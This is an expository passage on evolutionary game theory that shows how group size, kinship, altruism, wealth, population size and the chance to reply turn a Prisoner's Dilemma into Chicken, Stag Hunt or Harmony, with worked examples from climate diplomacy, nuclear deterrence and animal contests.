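| Group size N | Lone contributor's slice b/N | Kind of game | Share of cooperators | Average payoff | Payoff if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | Harmony | 100% | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | Chicken | 59% | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | Chicken | 25% | 2 | 3.63 |
| 6 | 2 | tie | 0% | 0 | 1.94 |
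| 8 | 1.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | 0 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 1 | Deadlock | 0% | 0 | just below 0 |

At N = 4 the two types coexist. At N = 8 defection dominates, although everyone would get 0.99 instead of 0 if all cooperated. *Spatial effects in social dilemmas* (Hauert, 2006) describes the reverse change, where shrinking the group turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a snowdrift game and eventually into a game where cooperation dominates. But the condition for dominant defection can hold even when cooperation isn't worth having, as in this example once the group reaches 12.

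A larger group turns Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma only when its members have to split a fixed benefit. A cleared road isn't split this way, because it serves every driver however many there are. If the first contribution is worth 3 to every member regardless of N, and contributing has a cost of 2, a lone contributor always gains and the game stays Chicken at every size. With w = 0.5, the share of cooperators is 25% in groups of 4, 11% in groups of 8 and 4% in groups of 20. Cooperation becomes rarer because a larger group has more members who might contribute instead, but it never disappears.

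The factor w affects greed but does not appear in the formula for fear, so changing it cannot turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken. Hauert and colleagues illustrate all four outcomes with groups of five and b = 10, so a lone contributor's share is 2.

| Cost of contributing | Diminishing returns (w = 3/4) | Increasing returns (w = 4/3) |
|---|---|---|
| c = 3 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt: cooperation spreads from a start above 32% |
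| c = 1 | Chicken: 64% cooperate | Harmony |

At w = 1, greed and fear are equal, as in the donation game, and a change in group size can turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a game where investing is dominant without producing Chicken in between. The usual laboratory public goods game has w = 1. In Doebeli and Hauert's example, six players start with $10 each, and the experimenter triples whatever they put into a common pool and divides it equally among them. Each dollar invested returns 50 cents to the investor, so investing nothing is dominant, although all six would end up with $30 if everybody invested everything. With two players, each dollar returns $1.50, so investing everything is dominant. With three, an investor breaks even.

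In a two-player game, the gain from cooperating changes in a straight line as cooperators become more common, so it can change sign only once. With three players it can change sign twice, as Hauert and colleagues show by letting defectors compete with each other for the benefit. Suppose N = 3, b = 3, c = 1.1 and w = 0.9, and each defector's payoff is halved in groups with one cooperator and two defectors. Cooperating then lowers a player's payoff by 0.1 if nobody else cooperates, raises it by 0.3 if one other player does, and lowers it by 0.29 if both do. A population that starts with fewer than about 15% cooperators loses them all, and one that starts with more settles at about 65% cooperators. As in the Stag Hunt, the outcome depends on where the population starts, but the better outcome is a mixture of cooperators and defectors, as in Chicken.

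### Climate negotiations

DeCanio and Fremstad (2013), in *Game theory and climate diplomacy*, consider two great powers that can each abate greenhouse gas emissions or pollute. They keep only games in which both sides prefer joint abatement to joint pollution and each side's pollution harms the other, which leaves 25 of the 144 possible games, counting mirror images separately. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if each government's worst fear is losing economic and military strength by abating while its rival pollutes. It is Chicken if joint pollution is the worst outcome for both.

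On this reading, new evidence that climate change is more dangerous lowers P and pushes the negotiations towards Chicken. But DeCanio and Fremstad conclude that severe risk points to the Stag Hunt, which they call the Coordination Game. They reason that the atmosphere cannot absorb the usual emissions of even one major economy, so a power that pollutes alone brings disaster on itself too, and joint abatement becomes the best outcome for both sides.

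The two conclusions differ over how much damage a single polluter can do, and the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 10, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −4 makes the difference easy to calculate. Suppose climate damage takes D from each player if both pollute, and a fraction q of D from each if only one does. Then

greed = 7 − qD  
fear = 4 − (1 − q)D

Let D = 10. If a lone polluter does a fifth of the damage (q = 0.2), greed is 5 and fear is −4, so the game is Chicken. If it does four fifths (q = 0.8), greed is −1 and fear is 2, so the game is a Stag Hunt. For q between 0.6 and 0.7, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. Identifying the game therefore requires knowing how much of the damage one polluter can do alone, as well as how bad the catastrophe would be.

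Whether the game is Chicken or the Prisoner's Dilemma affects what a cautious government would do. DeCanio and Fremstad consider governments that choose the move whose worst possible result is least bad. Two such governments would both abate in Chicken, because polluting risks the worst outcome, but would both pollute in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Joint abatement in Chicken is fragile, though, because either side could gain by polluting while the other remains cautious.

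In *Transitions in the negotiations on climate change* (2012), Pittel and Rübbelke fit both games into one table by giving each side three levels of climate protection instead of two. They examine how ancillary benefits and first-mover advantages influence the negotiators. An ancillary benefit is something a country gains from abating apart from the effect on the climate, such as cleaner air. In a two-move game it works like the payment to drivers who dig. If greed is 7 and fear is 4, cleaner air worth 5 to each country that abates lowers greed to 2 and fear to −1, which turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken.

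Historical emissions don't show whether the countries have been playing the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken. *The Strategic Dynamics of the Anthropocene* (Banihashemi, Storm and Barfuss, 2026) fitted two-player games to global CO2 emissions from 1850 to 2022. In its model, two blocs of emitters gradually learn which move gives the higher payoff, and emissions are proportional to how much the blocs defect. When the two blocs were allowed to differ, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken both fitted the record well, while the Stag Hunt and Harmony fitted badly. These results are evidence against DeCanio and Fremstad's conclusion, at least as a description of past behaviour.

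The evidence separating the Prisoner's Dilemma from Chicken is much weaker. The Prisoner's Dilemma received 99% of the weight in the formal comparison, but Banihashemi and colleagues left Chicken out of that comparison because its fit split into two solutions instead of converging on one. One closely resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma fit: the larger bloc's greed is 0.38 rather than 0.34, its share of emissions is 75% rather than 79%, and the scores for predictive accuracy are 159.3 and 158.5. The main difference is the sign of fear. The other Chicken solution scored 199.2, but that score isn't comparable because the solution used starting assumptions taken from the data.

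The model's structure helps explain why fear is so hard to estimate. Emissions were low for much of the record, so in the model both blocs start out mostly cooperating. Fear counts only against a defector, so greed drives most of the growth. In the Prisoner's Dilemma fit, a 20% change in the larger bloc's greed shifts projected emissions up to 2100 by 26%, while the same change in its fear shifts them by only 1%. The two games differ more in their forecasts. The Prisoner's Dilemma leads both blocs to full defection, while in Chicken the smaller bloc eventually gives way and emissions level off at about 37 or 50 billion tonnes a year, depending on the solution.

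### Money, food and what drives behaviour

The conditions C > V and b > c compare quantities that may have no obvious common unit. For example, sticklebacks, small fish that often approach a predator in pairs to inspect it, gain information but risk being eaten. Hauert and colleagues report that experiments on sticklebacks have confirmed only that T > R > S. Nobody has established where P ranks, so the fish may be playing either game.

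Even when every payoff is in the same unit, that unit may be the wrong one. Ito and colleagues argue that the entries in a payoff table are gains, and that the value of a gain depends on how much the player already has. If wealth grows or shrinks by a random factor in each period, a player maximises long-run growth by maximising the expected logarithm of that factor. A gain of g is then worth log[(w + g)/w] to a player with wealth w (not the w of the group model). The same gain is worth more to a poorer player, and a loss of nearly all the player's wealth has a large negative value.

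Take a prize V = 4 and an injury cost C = 3. Since V > C, the usual condition makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which every animal should be a Hawk. For an animal with wealth w, however, a fight between two Hawks is worth

½ log[(w + 4)/w] + ½ log[(w − 3)/w]

and retreating is worth 0. The two are equal when (w + 4)(w − 3) = w², which gives w = 12. In general the border lies at w = VC/(V − C). Animals with more than 12 are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and poorer ones are in Chicken. At a wealth of 20 a fight is worth about 0.01, and at a wealth of 5 it is worth −0.16, so the poorer animal does better to play Dove against a Hawk. At a wealth of 3 a lost fight would wipe the animal out, and Ito and colleagues find that Dove is then better however many Hawks there are.

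Wealth doesn't move the border in their snowdrift game. If c is at least b, defecting is the better move at every level of wealth, because digging alone brings a certain loss, or at best nothing, and no increasing utility function makes a certain loss better than zero. The Hawk-Dove border moves because P is an average over winning and losing, so its value to a player depends on their attitude to risk. Wealth can still change the mixture in the snowdrift game when b exceeds c. With b = 4 and c = 3, the stable share of cooperators is 40% if the payoffs are taken at face value and 50% if every driver has a wealth of 5.

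Ito and colleagues conclude that cooperation should be more common than earlier theory suggested, particularly among the poor. They base this on calculations rather than observed behaviour, and they apply a formula for long-run growth to a single contest. In their own Stag Hunt results, poor players choose the hare, which is the safe move but also the uncooperative one. The calculations therefore support a narrower claim, that poor players avoid gambles and so cooperate only in games where cooperating is the safer move.

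## Counting the other player's payoff: kinship, concern and rivalry

Payoffs also change when players take each other's payoffs into account. Suppose a brother and sister are stuck on either side of the snowdrift. In the simplest model, each adds r times the other's payoff to their own. If r = 0.5, a player who gets 10 by staying in the car while the other digs alone and gets −4 values that outcome at 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 8. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, calls a positive r altruism, a zero r selfishness and a negative r spite.

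### Why greed and fear disappear at different weights

With the weight included, the four payoffs become

T′ = T + rS  
R′ = R + rR  
S′ = S + rT  
P′ = P + rP

and the two incentives to defect become

greed′ = (T − R) − r(R − S)  
fear′ = (P − S) − r(T − P)

Cooperating with a cooperator instead of defecting raises the other player's payoff from S to R, so the weight r lowers greed by r(R − S). Cooperating with a defector raises it from P to T, so the weight lowers fear by r(T − P). Cooperating is therefore the better choice against a cooperator when r > (T − R)/(R − S), and against a defector when r > (P − S)/(T − P).

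In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 10, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −4, these thresholds are 4/10 = 0.4 and 7/7 = 1. At r = 0.5 the payoffs become T = 8, R = 4.5, S = 1 and P = 0, which is Chicken. A brother who digs alone loses 4 and gives his sister 10, which counts as 5 for him and exceeds his loss. If she is already digging, joining her lowers his own payoff by 7 and raises hers by 7, which counts as only 3.5 for him. In a population that evolves by these weighted payoffs, 2 in 9 players cooperate.

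As r rises, the smaller of greed and fear vanishes first. Dividing all the weighted payoffs by 1 + r leaves the game unchanged, and afterwards both differences have fallen by the same amount, r(T − S)/(1 + r). In the example this is 14 × 0.5/1.5, or about 4.7, so fear falls from 4 to below zero and greed falls from 7 to about 2.3. A Prisoner's Dilemma therefore passes through Chicken as r rises if greed exceeds fear, and through the Stag Hunt if fear exceeds greed. If the two are equal, the game goes straight to Harmony.

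| Prisoner's Dilemma (T, R, P, S) | Greed | Fear | Fear vanishes at | Greed vanishes at | Game at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 3, 0, −4 (the drift) | 7 | 4 | r = 0.40 | r = 1.00 | Chicken |
| 4, 3, 0, −3 | 1 | 3 | r = 0.75 | r = 0.17 | Stag Hunt |
| 10, 6, 0, −4 (a donation game) | 4 | 4 | r = 0.40 | r = 0.40 | Harmony |

The donation game in the last row has b = 10 and c = 4, and its single threshold is c/b = 0.4. This is the same condition as Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964 to explain help between relatives. Help evolves under this rule when rb > c, where r is how closely the two are related.

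Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the Dilemma*, derive the same thresholds and compare R + P with T + S to find which game lies between them. This is equivalent to comparing greed with fear, since greed minus fear equals (T + S) − (R + P). Their main derivation has the two cases right, but their concluding section swaps them.

Depending on the path, cooperation increases gradually or all at once as r rises. In the first row, the stable share of cooperators climbs from 0 at r = 0.4 to 22% at r = 0.5, 59% at r = 0.7 and 100% at r = 1. In the second row, a population of defectors keeps defecting until r reaches 0.75, then switches entirely to cooperation. In the donation game, the switch happens at r = 0.4.

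Greed vanishes at exactly r = 1 in every snowdrift and Hawk-Dove game, because T + S = 2R in both. If T + S is larger than 2R, greed remains even at r = 1. In Maynard Smith and Price's game between Hawk and Mouse, two players who valued each other's payoffs as much as their own would still do best if one played Hawk and the other played Mouse, because a Hawk and a Mouse together earn more than two Mice.

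### Relatives who share a move

Biologists often take r to be genetic relatedness, the probability that two individuals share a gene through a common ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins. A player's own payoff plus r times the relative's payoff is then a version of what Hamilton called inclusive fitness.

Kinship can also enter the calculation in another way. Relatives tend to inherit the same behaviour, so a cooperator with cooperating relatives meets cooperators more often than chance would suggest. Suppose that a player meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. Then

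greed″ = (T − R) − r(T − P)  
fear″ = (P − S) − r(R − S)

The threshold is (P − S)/(R − S) for fear and (T − R)/(T − P) for greed, which are the weighting method's thresholds with the denominators swapped. At r = 0.5, siblings at the big drift are in different games under the two methods.

| Method | Greed at r = 0.5 | Fear at r = 0.5 | Game | Fear vanishes at | Greed vanishes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
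| Own payoff plus r times the other's | 3.5 | −1 | Chicken | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Meeting one's own type with probability r | 2 | 0.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.57 | 0.70 |

Suppose a rare gene makes its carriers dig. The weighting method counts half of the 10 that a sister in her car gains when her brother digs in the gene's favor. But a sister who stays in her car doesn't carry the gene, so her extra offspring do nothing to spread it. Only help to other carriers spreads the gene, and because they are digging too, they gain 7 from that help, not 10. Half of 7 is 3.5, which is less than the 4 a carrier loses by digging, so the gene dies out.

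The biologist Alan Grafen pointed out this error in 1979, using Hawk-Dove between relatives. In *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games* (2000), the economist Theodore Bergstrom explains Grafen's argument and the reply that W. G. S. Hines and Maynard Smith published, also in 1979. They accepted the correction and named the corrected quantity personal fitness. It counts the help an individual receives from relatives, whereas inclusive fitness counts the help it gives. Bergstrom says that under inclusive fitness one acts as if a relative's survival were worth r times one's own, while under personal fitness one acts as if the relative will copy one's move with probability r.

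*Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) checks both methods against the evolution of a population in which each individual inherits a fixed move. Its game is the donation game with d added to each player's payoff when both cooperate, so d equals fear minus greed. When d is zero, both methods predict the outcome correctly. When d is not zero, only personal fitness does. The two methods therefore give different predictions in exactly those Prisoner's Dilemmas that become another game before they become Harmony.

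#### When a gene sets a probability

Inclusive fitness can favor cooperation more easily if genes set a probability of cooperating instead of a fixed move. Suppose a rare mutant that digs with probability p appears in a population of defectors at the big drift. Half the time it meets a sibling with the same gene and earns 6p − 3p² on average. Otherwise it meets a defector and earns −4p on average, so its overall average is p − 1.5p². A mutant that always digs gets −0.5 and fails, but one that digs a third of the time gets 0.17 and spreads. Digging occasionally works better because a second digger adds nothing to a pair's total payoff, and relatives who dig only occasionally seldom both dig.

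The population settles where everyone digs with probability 2/9, the same mixture that the weighting method gives. Grafen found the same agreement in Hawk-Dove and remarked that inclusive fitness "amazingly happens to give the correct answer". Hines and Maynard Smith extended the comparison to games with any number of pure moves. A mixture that is an equilibrium under personal fitness is also one under inclusive fitness, but an equilibrium under inclusive fitness may not be one under personal fitness. Bergstrom reverses this in one passage, but the corollary and its proof give the direction stated here.

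When fear exceeds greed, an equilibrium under inclusive fitness may not resist invasion by mutants. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 0 and −3, inclusive fitness at r = 0.4 gives an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates half the time. But a mutant that always cooperates, or never does, earns 1.2 against the residents' 1.0, because its siblings are more likely to make the same move as it does.

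Relatedness r has a large effect in Hawk-Dove under either kind of inheritance. If animals inherit a fixed move, the share of Hawks is V/C − r/(1 − r), where V is the prize and C is the cost of injury. If they inherit a probability of playing Hawk, that probability is (V/C)(1 − r)/(1 + r). Values above 1 mean that every animal plays Hawk, and values below 0 mean that none does. The table uses V = 4, with C = 6 in the Chicken columns and C = 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma columns.

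| Relatedness | Chicken: Hawks, fixed moves | Chicken: Hawk probability | Prisoner's Dilemma: Hawks, fixed moves | Prisoner's Dilemma: Hawk probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 1/4 | 33% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 1/2 | 0% | 22% | 100% | 67% |

In Chicken, full siblings who inherit fixed moves never fight, while those who inherit a probability of fighting sometimes do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, siblings with fixed moves always fight, while the others don't always do so. Which form of inheritance makes siblings more peaceful therefore depends on the game.

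#### Older and younger siblings

Bergstrom also finds a case in which inclusive fitness gives the right answer for fixed moves. Siblings often have different roles, such as older and younger. If separate, unlinked genes control what an animal does in each role, a mutation in one gene changes only one sibling's move, as the weighting method assumes.

At the big drift with r = 0.5, a family in which the older sibling always digs and the younger never does is stable. A gene that made the older one stay in the car would raise its carrier's payoff by 4 and lower the younger's by 10. The younger carries the gene half the time, so the 10 counts as 5 and the net loss is 1. A gene that made the younger one dig as well would lower its carrier's payoff by 7 and raise the older's by 7, which counts as 3.5, for a net loss of 3.5. The family therefore plays one of the two lopsided equilibria of Chicken,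 even though the unweighted payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Taylor and Nowak use the weighting method to model kin selection between inherited cooperators and defectors, the case Grafen warned about. Their kin selection thresholds are reliable for the donation game but not for other Prisoner's Dilemmas. The method is right for people who care about each other and choose accordingly, because the weighted payoffs then describe what they want.

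The formulas for meeting one's own type also apply outside families. In Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), *Evolution of Cooperation*, r is the probability that a player meets its own type, whatever the cause. They find that a population of diggers resists defectors when r exceeds the cost of digging divided by the total benefit to both drivers. The same rule gives a threshold of 6/20 = 0.3 for the drift that costs 6, which is a Chicken game, and 14/20 = 0.7 for the drift that costs 14, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

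Taylor and Nowak's model of competition between groups has the same thresholds, with r replaced by m/(m + n), where m is the number of groups and n is their maximum size. Individuals play only within their group, and groups of cooperators grow and split faster. With groups of 100 and the payoffs of the big drift, defection is dominant with up to 133 groups, the combined game is Chicken with 134 to 233, and it is Harmony with 234 or more. The result assumes weak selection, large m and n, and groups that rarely split.

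Researchers disagree about whether relatedness always helps cooperation. *Inclusive Fitness and Game Theory* argues that it does, using the Stag Hunt and the snowdrift game as examples. *Games among relatives revisited* (Allen and Nowak, 2015) finds that interaction between siblings promotes cooperation in strict dilemmas such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not necessarily in other games. In the formulas above, a higher r lowers greed whenever T > P and lowers fear whenever R > S. Both conditions hold for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, so in an infinite population, a case where relatedness doesn't help cooperation would need different payoffs or a model in which relatives also affect each other in some other way.

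### Rivalry and small populations

A negative weight has the opposite effect. In the Chicken game with T = 10, R = 7, S = 4 and P = 0, fear is −4 − 10r, which becomes positive when r falls below −0.4. Greed is 3 − 3r, which grows as r falls. At r = −0.5 the payoffs become T = 8, R = 3.5, S = −1 and P = 0, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who gives in to a defector still avoids the crash and gets 4, but the rival's 10 now counts as a loss of 5. At r = −1 each player cares only about the difference between the two payoffs. Mutual cooperation is then worth no more than mutual defection, so the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

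Weighting the other player's payoff by r and then by −r restores the original payoffs, except for a change of scale. The big drift became a Chicken game at r = 0.5. Applying r = −0.5 to that game gives T = 7.5, R = 2.25, S = −3 and P = 0, which are the original payoffs multiplied by 0.75.

Evolution can produce such a weight even if no animal cares what happens to another. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended evolutionary stability to finite populations and found that stable behaviour in them is "spiteful". An individual gains by lowering its competitors' payoffs as well as by raising its own, and lowering theirs helps it more when the population is smaller.

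Take a population of N individuals in which everyone plays everyone else, and suppose that one cooperates. The cooperator meets only defectors and earns S. Each defector meets the cooperator in one of its N − 1 contests, and so earns P + (T − P)/(N − 1) on average. The cooperator does better if

S − T/(N − 1) > P − P/(N − 1)

which is the weighted comparison with r = −1/(N − 1). In the Chicken game, a cooperator in a population of three earns 4 while each defector earns 10/2 = 5, so cooperation can't spread. In a population of four the defectors earn only 10/3, or 3.33, and the cooperator does better. The weight is −0.5 in the first population and −0.33 in the second, on either side of the border at −0.4.

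| Population size N | Weight | Probability of cooperating in the stable mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.50 | 0% |
| 4 | −0.33 | 14% |
| 10 | −0.11 | 46% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 56% |
| infinite | 0 | 57% |

The effect shrinks quickly as the population grows. Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, reports that Schaffer found the same pattern in Hawk-Dove, with more Hawk play in smaller populations and a difference that disappears as the population approaches infinity.

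But Neill shows that the correction can matter in a population of any finite size when two payoffs are tied. In one example, T = R = 2, S = 0 and P = −1, which is on the border between Chicken and Harmony. In an infinite population, cooperators drive out a few defectors. In a finite one, the negative weight makes greed slightly positive, so the game becomes Chicken and about three defectors survive however large the population is. A few cooperators can't survive in the same way at the tie between Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, where S = P, because the negative weight makes fear positive and a lone cooperator does worse than the defectors.

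### Routes to cooperation

Kinship and concern are only two of the ways to change a game. *On Phase Transitions to Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Helbing and Lozano, 2010) classifies such changes by the games they pass through and calls the sequences of games "routes to cooperation".

| Route | Sequence | What happens to a population of defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma → Harmony | switches to full cooperation |
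| 2 | Prisoner's Dilemma → Stag Hunt | switches only if a chance fluctuation is big enough |
| 3 | Prisoner's Dilemma → Chicken | moves gradually to a mixture |
| 4 | Prisoner's Dilemma → Chicken → Harmony | moves gradually to full cooperation |
| 5 | Prisoner's Dilemma → Stag Hunt → Harmony | may switch early, and must switch in Harmony |
| 6 | Prisoner's Dilemma → Chicken → Harmony → Stag Hunt | moves to full cooperation and stays there |

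Their replicator equation uses λ1 for S − P, or minus fear, and λ2 for T − R, or greed. They track λ, the average of λ1 and λ2, which equals (greed − fear)/2. Kin selection, group selection and network reciprocity (the advantage cooperators get from clustering with neighbours) raise λ1 and leave λ unchanged, so they lower greed and fear by equal amounts. In the donation game λ is zero, and these mechanisms all follow route 1.

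For other Prisoner's Dilemmas, Helbing and Lozano write that the same mechanisms follow route 4 if λ starts negative and route 5 if it starts positive. Their equation implies the opposite. If λ is positive, greed is larger than fear, so fear reaches zero first and the game becomes Chicken, which is route 4. If λ is negative, greed reaches zero first and the game becomes a Stag Hunt, which is route 5. At the big drift, λ is 1.5, and kinship turned that game into Chicken.

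The weighting method for kin selection leaves λ unchanged once the payoffs are divided by 1 + r. If kin selection instead means that relatives meet their own type more often, λ is multiplied by 1 − r. That doesn't change the sign of λ for any r below 1, so the games stay in the same order.

Route 6 shows that two populations with the same final payoffs can behave differently if only one of them was temporarily paid for digging alone. Suppose a government pays 8 to everyone who digs at the big drift. Greed falls from 7 to −1 and fear from 4 to −4, so the game becomes Harmony and everybody ends up digging. The government can then stop paying people who dig alone. Fear returns to 4 and the game becomes a Stag Hunt, but cooperation survives because more than 80% of the population is digging. If the government had paid only pairs of diggers from the start, the game would have become the same Stag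 Hunt immediately, and a population of defectors would have kept defecting.

Helbing and Lozano also describe a change that the four games don't cover, in which group pressure punishes anyone who exploits a cooperator. The pressure is strongest when defection is common and disappears when everyone cooperates. For example, let greed at the big drift be 7 − 30(1 − x), where x is the share of cooperators. Fear is still 4, and greed is still 7 when everyone cooperates, so a lone cooperator among defectors does no better than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither does a population of cooperators facing a defector. But a population that starts with more than 19% cooperators settles at 71%. As in the groups of three whose defectors compete for the benefit, the population needs enough cooperators at the start to reach the stable mixture.

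### When concern itself evolves

So far r has been fixed. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* treats it as a trait that evolves. Each simulated individual gives weight 1 − δ to its own payoff and δ to the other's, so r = δ/(1 − δ). Two individuals who meet know each other's δ and play an equilibrium of the game with these weighted payoffs, but they reproduce according to their real payoffs. Everyone starts selfish, with δ = 0.

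In this notation, fear vanishes at δ = fear/(T − S) and greed at δ = greed/(T − S), so once again the smaller one vanishes first as δ rises. For an individual whose δ lies between the thresholds, a Prisoner's Dilemma becomes Chicken if greed exceeds fear, and a Stag Hunt if fear exceeds greed. In Chicken the individual cooperates with selfish players and defects on altruists, and in a Stag Hunt it does the reverse.

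The simulations use a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0 and vary R. Cooperation evolves only if R is above 4, where fear exceeds greed. Individuals who value the game as a Stag Hunt then put selfish players at a disadvantage by refusing to cooperate with them. The numbers of these conditional cooperators rise and fall in cycles. Once defectors are rare, unconditional cooperators do better, because they never withhold cooperation from each other. As unconditional cooperators spread, defectors return to exploit them, and the conditional cooperators gain again. When R is below 4, individuals between the thresholds reward selfish players, and defectors take over. The paper's abstract says that the evolved agents solve every strategic problem in two-player, two-move games, but its own results show an exception for Prisoner's Dilemmas with R below 4, which include the big drift.

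In Chicken, altruism rises to the level at which greed vanishes and stops there. The simulated players use the mixed equilibrium of the game with payoffs as they value them, and in that equilibrium each player's probability of cooperating leaves the other player indifferent between cooperating and defecting. A more altruistic player is indifferent only if the partner cooperates more often. In the example with T = 10, R = 7, S = 4 and P = 0, the partner cooperates with probability 4/7 if the player is selfish and 6/7 if the player has r = 0.5. Altruism therefore benefits a player up to the threshold, beyond which the player cooperates unconditionally and others can exploit that.

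When the researchers had players use one of the two lopsided equilibria of Chicken instead, the population evolved to consist of pairs in which one player cooperates and the other defects.

Both results also require players to know each other's altruism. Otherwise, a partner would have no reason to treat an altruist differently, and the altruist would get nothing in return for what it gave away.

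## Letting players reply: sequential moves and repeated play

Unlike concern for the other player, a chance to reply changes what a defector can expect to gain without changing the payoffs. A driver who has started digging and sees the other driver sitting in the car can stop. Whether the driver would stop depends on whether S or P is higher, which is the only ranking that differs between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken.

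### One reply

Suppose both drivers choose at the same time, and the game ends if they make the same move. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator can either accept the payoffs S and T or retaliate by defecting, which gives both drivers P.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 10, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −4, a cooperator whose opponent defects retaliates, because 0 is better than −4. The driver who defected first therefore gets 0 instead of 10, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. In Chicken with T = 10, R = 7, S = 4 and P = 0, the cooperator keeps digging, because 4 is better than 0, and the defector gets 10. The table gives the payoff to each first move when both drivers foresee the reply.

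| First move | Prisoner's Dilemma: other cooperates | Prisoner's Dilemma: other defects | Chicken: other cooperates | Chicken: other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Defect | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

When players can reply, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual defection is still one, because a driver facing a defector gets 0 either way. Being able to reply changes nothing in Chicken. When moves are final, fear (P − S) is a reason to defect, but when players can reply, it is the gain from retaliating, so it protects cooperation.

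The political scientist Frank Zagare and the mathematician Marc Kilgour built a theory of deterrence on this comparison in *Perfect Deterrence* (2000). They call mutual cooperation the status quo and mutual defection conflict. A later summary, Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, defines a threat as credible if the player making it prefers conflict to giving in (P > S), and as capable if the other player prefers the status quo to conflict (R > P). When both players would gain by exploiting the other and both threats are capable, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if both threats are credible and Chicken if neither is.

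If only one player's threat to retaliate is credible, the game is Called Bluff, and letting the players reply doesn't change the outcome. Ann, who has the bad back, would stop digging if Bob didn't help, but Bob would keep digging if she left him to dig alone. So she still stays in the car and he still digs.

### Can a war be too costly to deter anyone?

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma above and change only the payoff from conflict.

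| Payoff from conflict, P | Game | Threat capable? | Threat credible? | Is mutual restraint an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Deadlock | no | yes | no |
| 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma | yes | yes | yes |
| −6 | Chicken | yes | no | no |

Making conflict worse first creates deterrence and then destroys it. Zagare describes the same two thresholds. Below the lower one, the threatened harm is too small to deter, and above the upper one, more harm no longer makes deterrence more likely. Zagare therefore favours minimum deterrence, with weapons destructive enough to deter but not so destructive that nobody believes the threat.

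Classical deterrence theory, the Cold War thinking that Zagare and Kilgour criticise, has no upper threshold, so the worse a war would be, the safer the peace. Kenneth Waltz wrote that the probability of war between nuclear rivals approaches zero. The theorists who modelled this as a game used Chicken, since nuclear war is the worst outcome for both sides. Zagare objects that the status quo isn't an equilibrium in Chicken either. To explain why it lasted, these theorists have to assume that a government is rational when a threat deters it and irrational when it threatens to start a war it would rather avoid.

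When players in Chicken can reply, it is a Nash equilibrium for both governments to follow the plan "cooperate, and retaliate if the other defects". A government that defected would get 0 instead of 7, and neither has to carry out its threat. But the plan relies on a threat that a government would not carry out if the other did defect. Reinhard Selten's perfectness criterion, which Zagare and Kilgour adopt, excludes such plans by requiring a rational choice at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

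Classical theorists had answers to this. One is to make giving in impossible, the standard example being a driver in Chicken who pulls off the steering wheel. Another, which Zagare and Kilgour examine, is a "threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose that defecting on a cooperator triggers a war with probability q, whatever the cooperator then prefers. In the Chicken example, defecting is then worth 10(1 − q), which is less than 7 if q is above 0.3. The risk has to be outside the cooperator's control, though. A government that could choose between running a 30% risk of war and giving in would expect 2.8 from the first and 4 from the second, so it would give in.

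Extra replies can also preserve the status quo in Chicken. In one of Zagare's games, a challenger decides whether to make a demand, a defender decides whether to resist, and the challenger then decides whether to hold firm. With the Chicken payoffs, a challenger who meets resistance backs down, because that gives it 4 rather than 0, and the defender gets 10. The defender therefore resists, and the challenger, foreseeing this, makes no demand and keeps the status quo payoff of 7. Deterrence works although neither side prefers conflict to giving in. If the challenger has the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs instead, it will hold firm, so the defender concedes and deterrence fails. The outcome depends on the challenger's preferences because the challenger has the last chance to back down, and a driver who removes the steering wheel gains by giving up that chance.

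Zagare concludes that a credible threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence, and cites studies of past crises to support the theory. In one, Vesna Danilovic found that a state's regional interests were a far better predictor of whether deterrence worked than the hard bargaining tactics that classical theorists recommended. This fits the idea that S and P differ between states, since giving in is worse for a state with more at stake. However, the review comes from one of the theory's founders, and the studies could not measure governments' preferences directly.

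### Tit-for-Tat against constant defection

Most drivers who share a road in winter meet at more than one snowdrift. Let w be the probability that two players meet again after each round, so that they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Tit-for-Tat is the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Two Tit-for-Tat players always cooperate. Against a player who always defects, Tit-for-Tat loses out once and then defects as well. The average payoffs per round are

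Tit-for-Tat against Tit-for-Tat: R  
Tit-for-Tat against constant defection: (1 − w)S + wP  
constant defection against Tit-for-Tat: (1 − w)T + wP  
constant defection against itself: P

If Tit-for-Tat takes the place of cooperating, the two incentives to defect become

greed = (T − R) − w(T − P)  
fear = (1 − w)(P − S)

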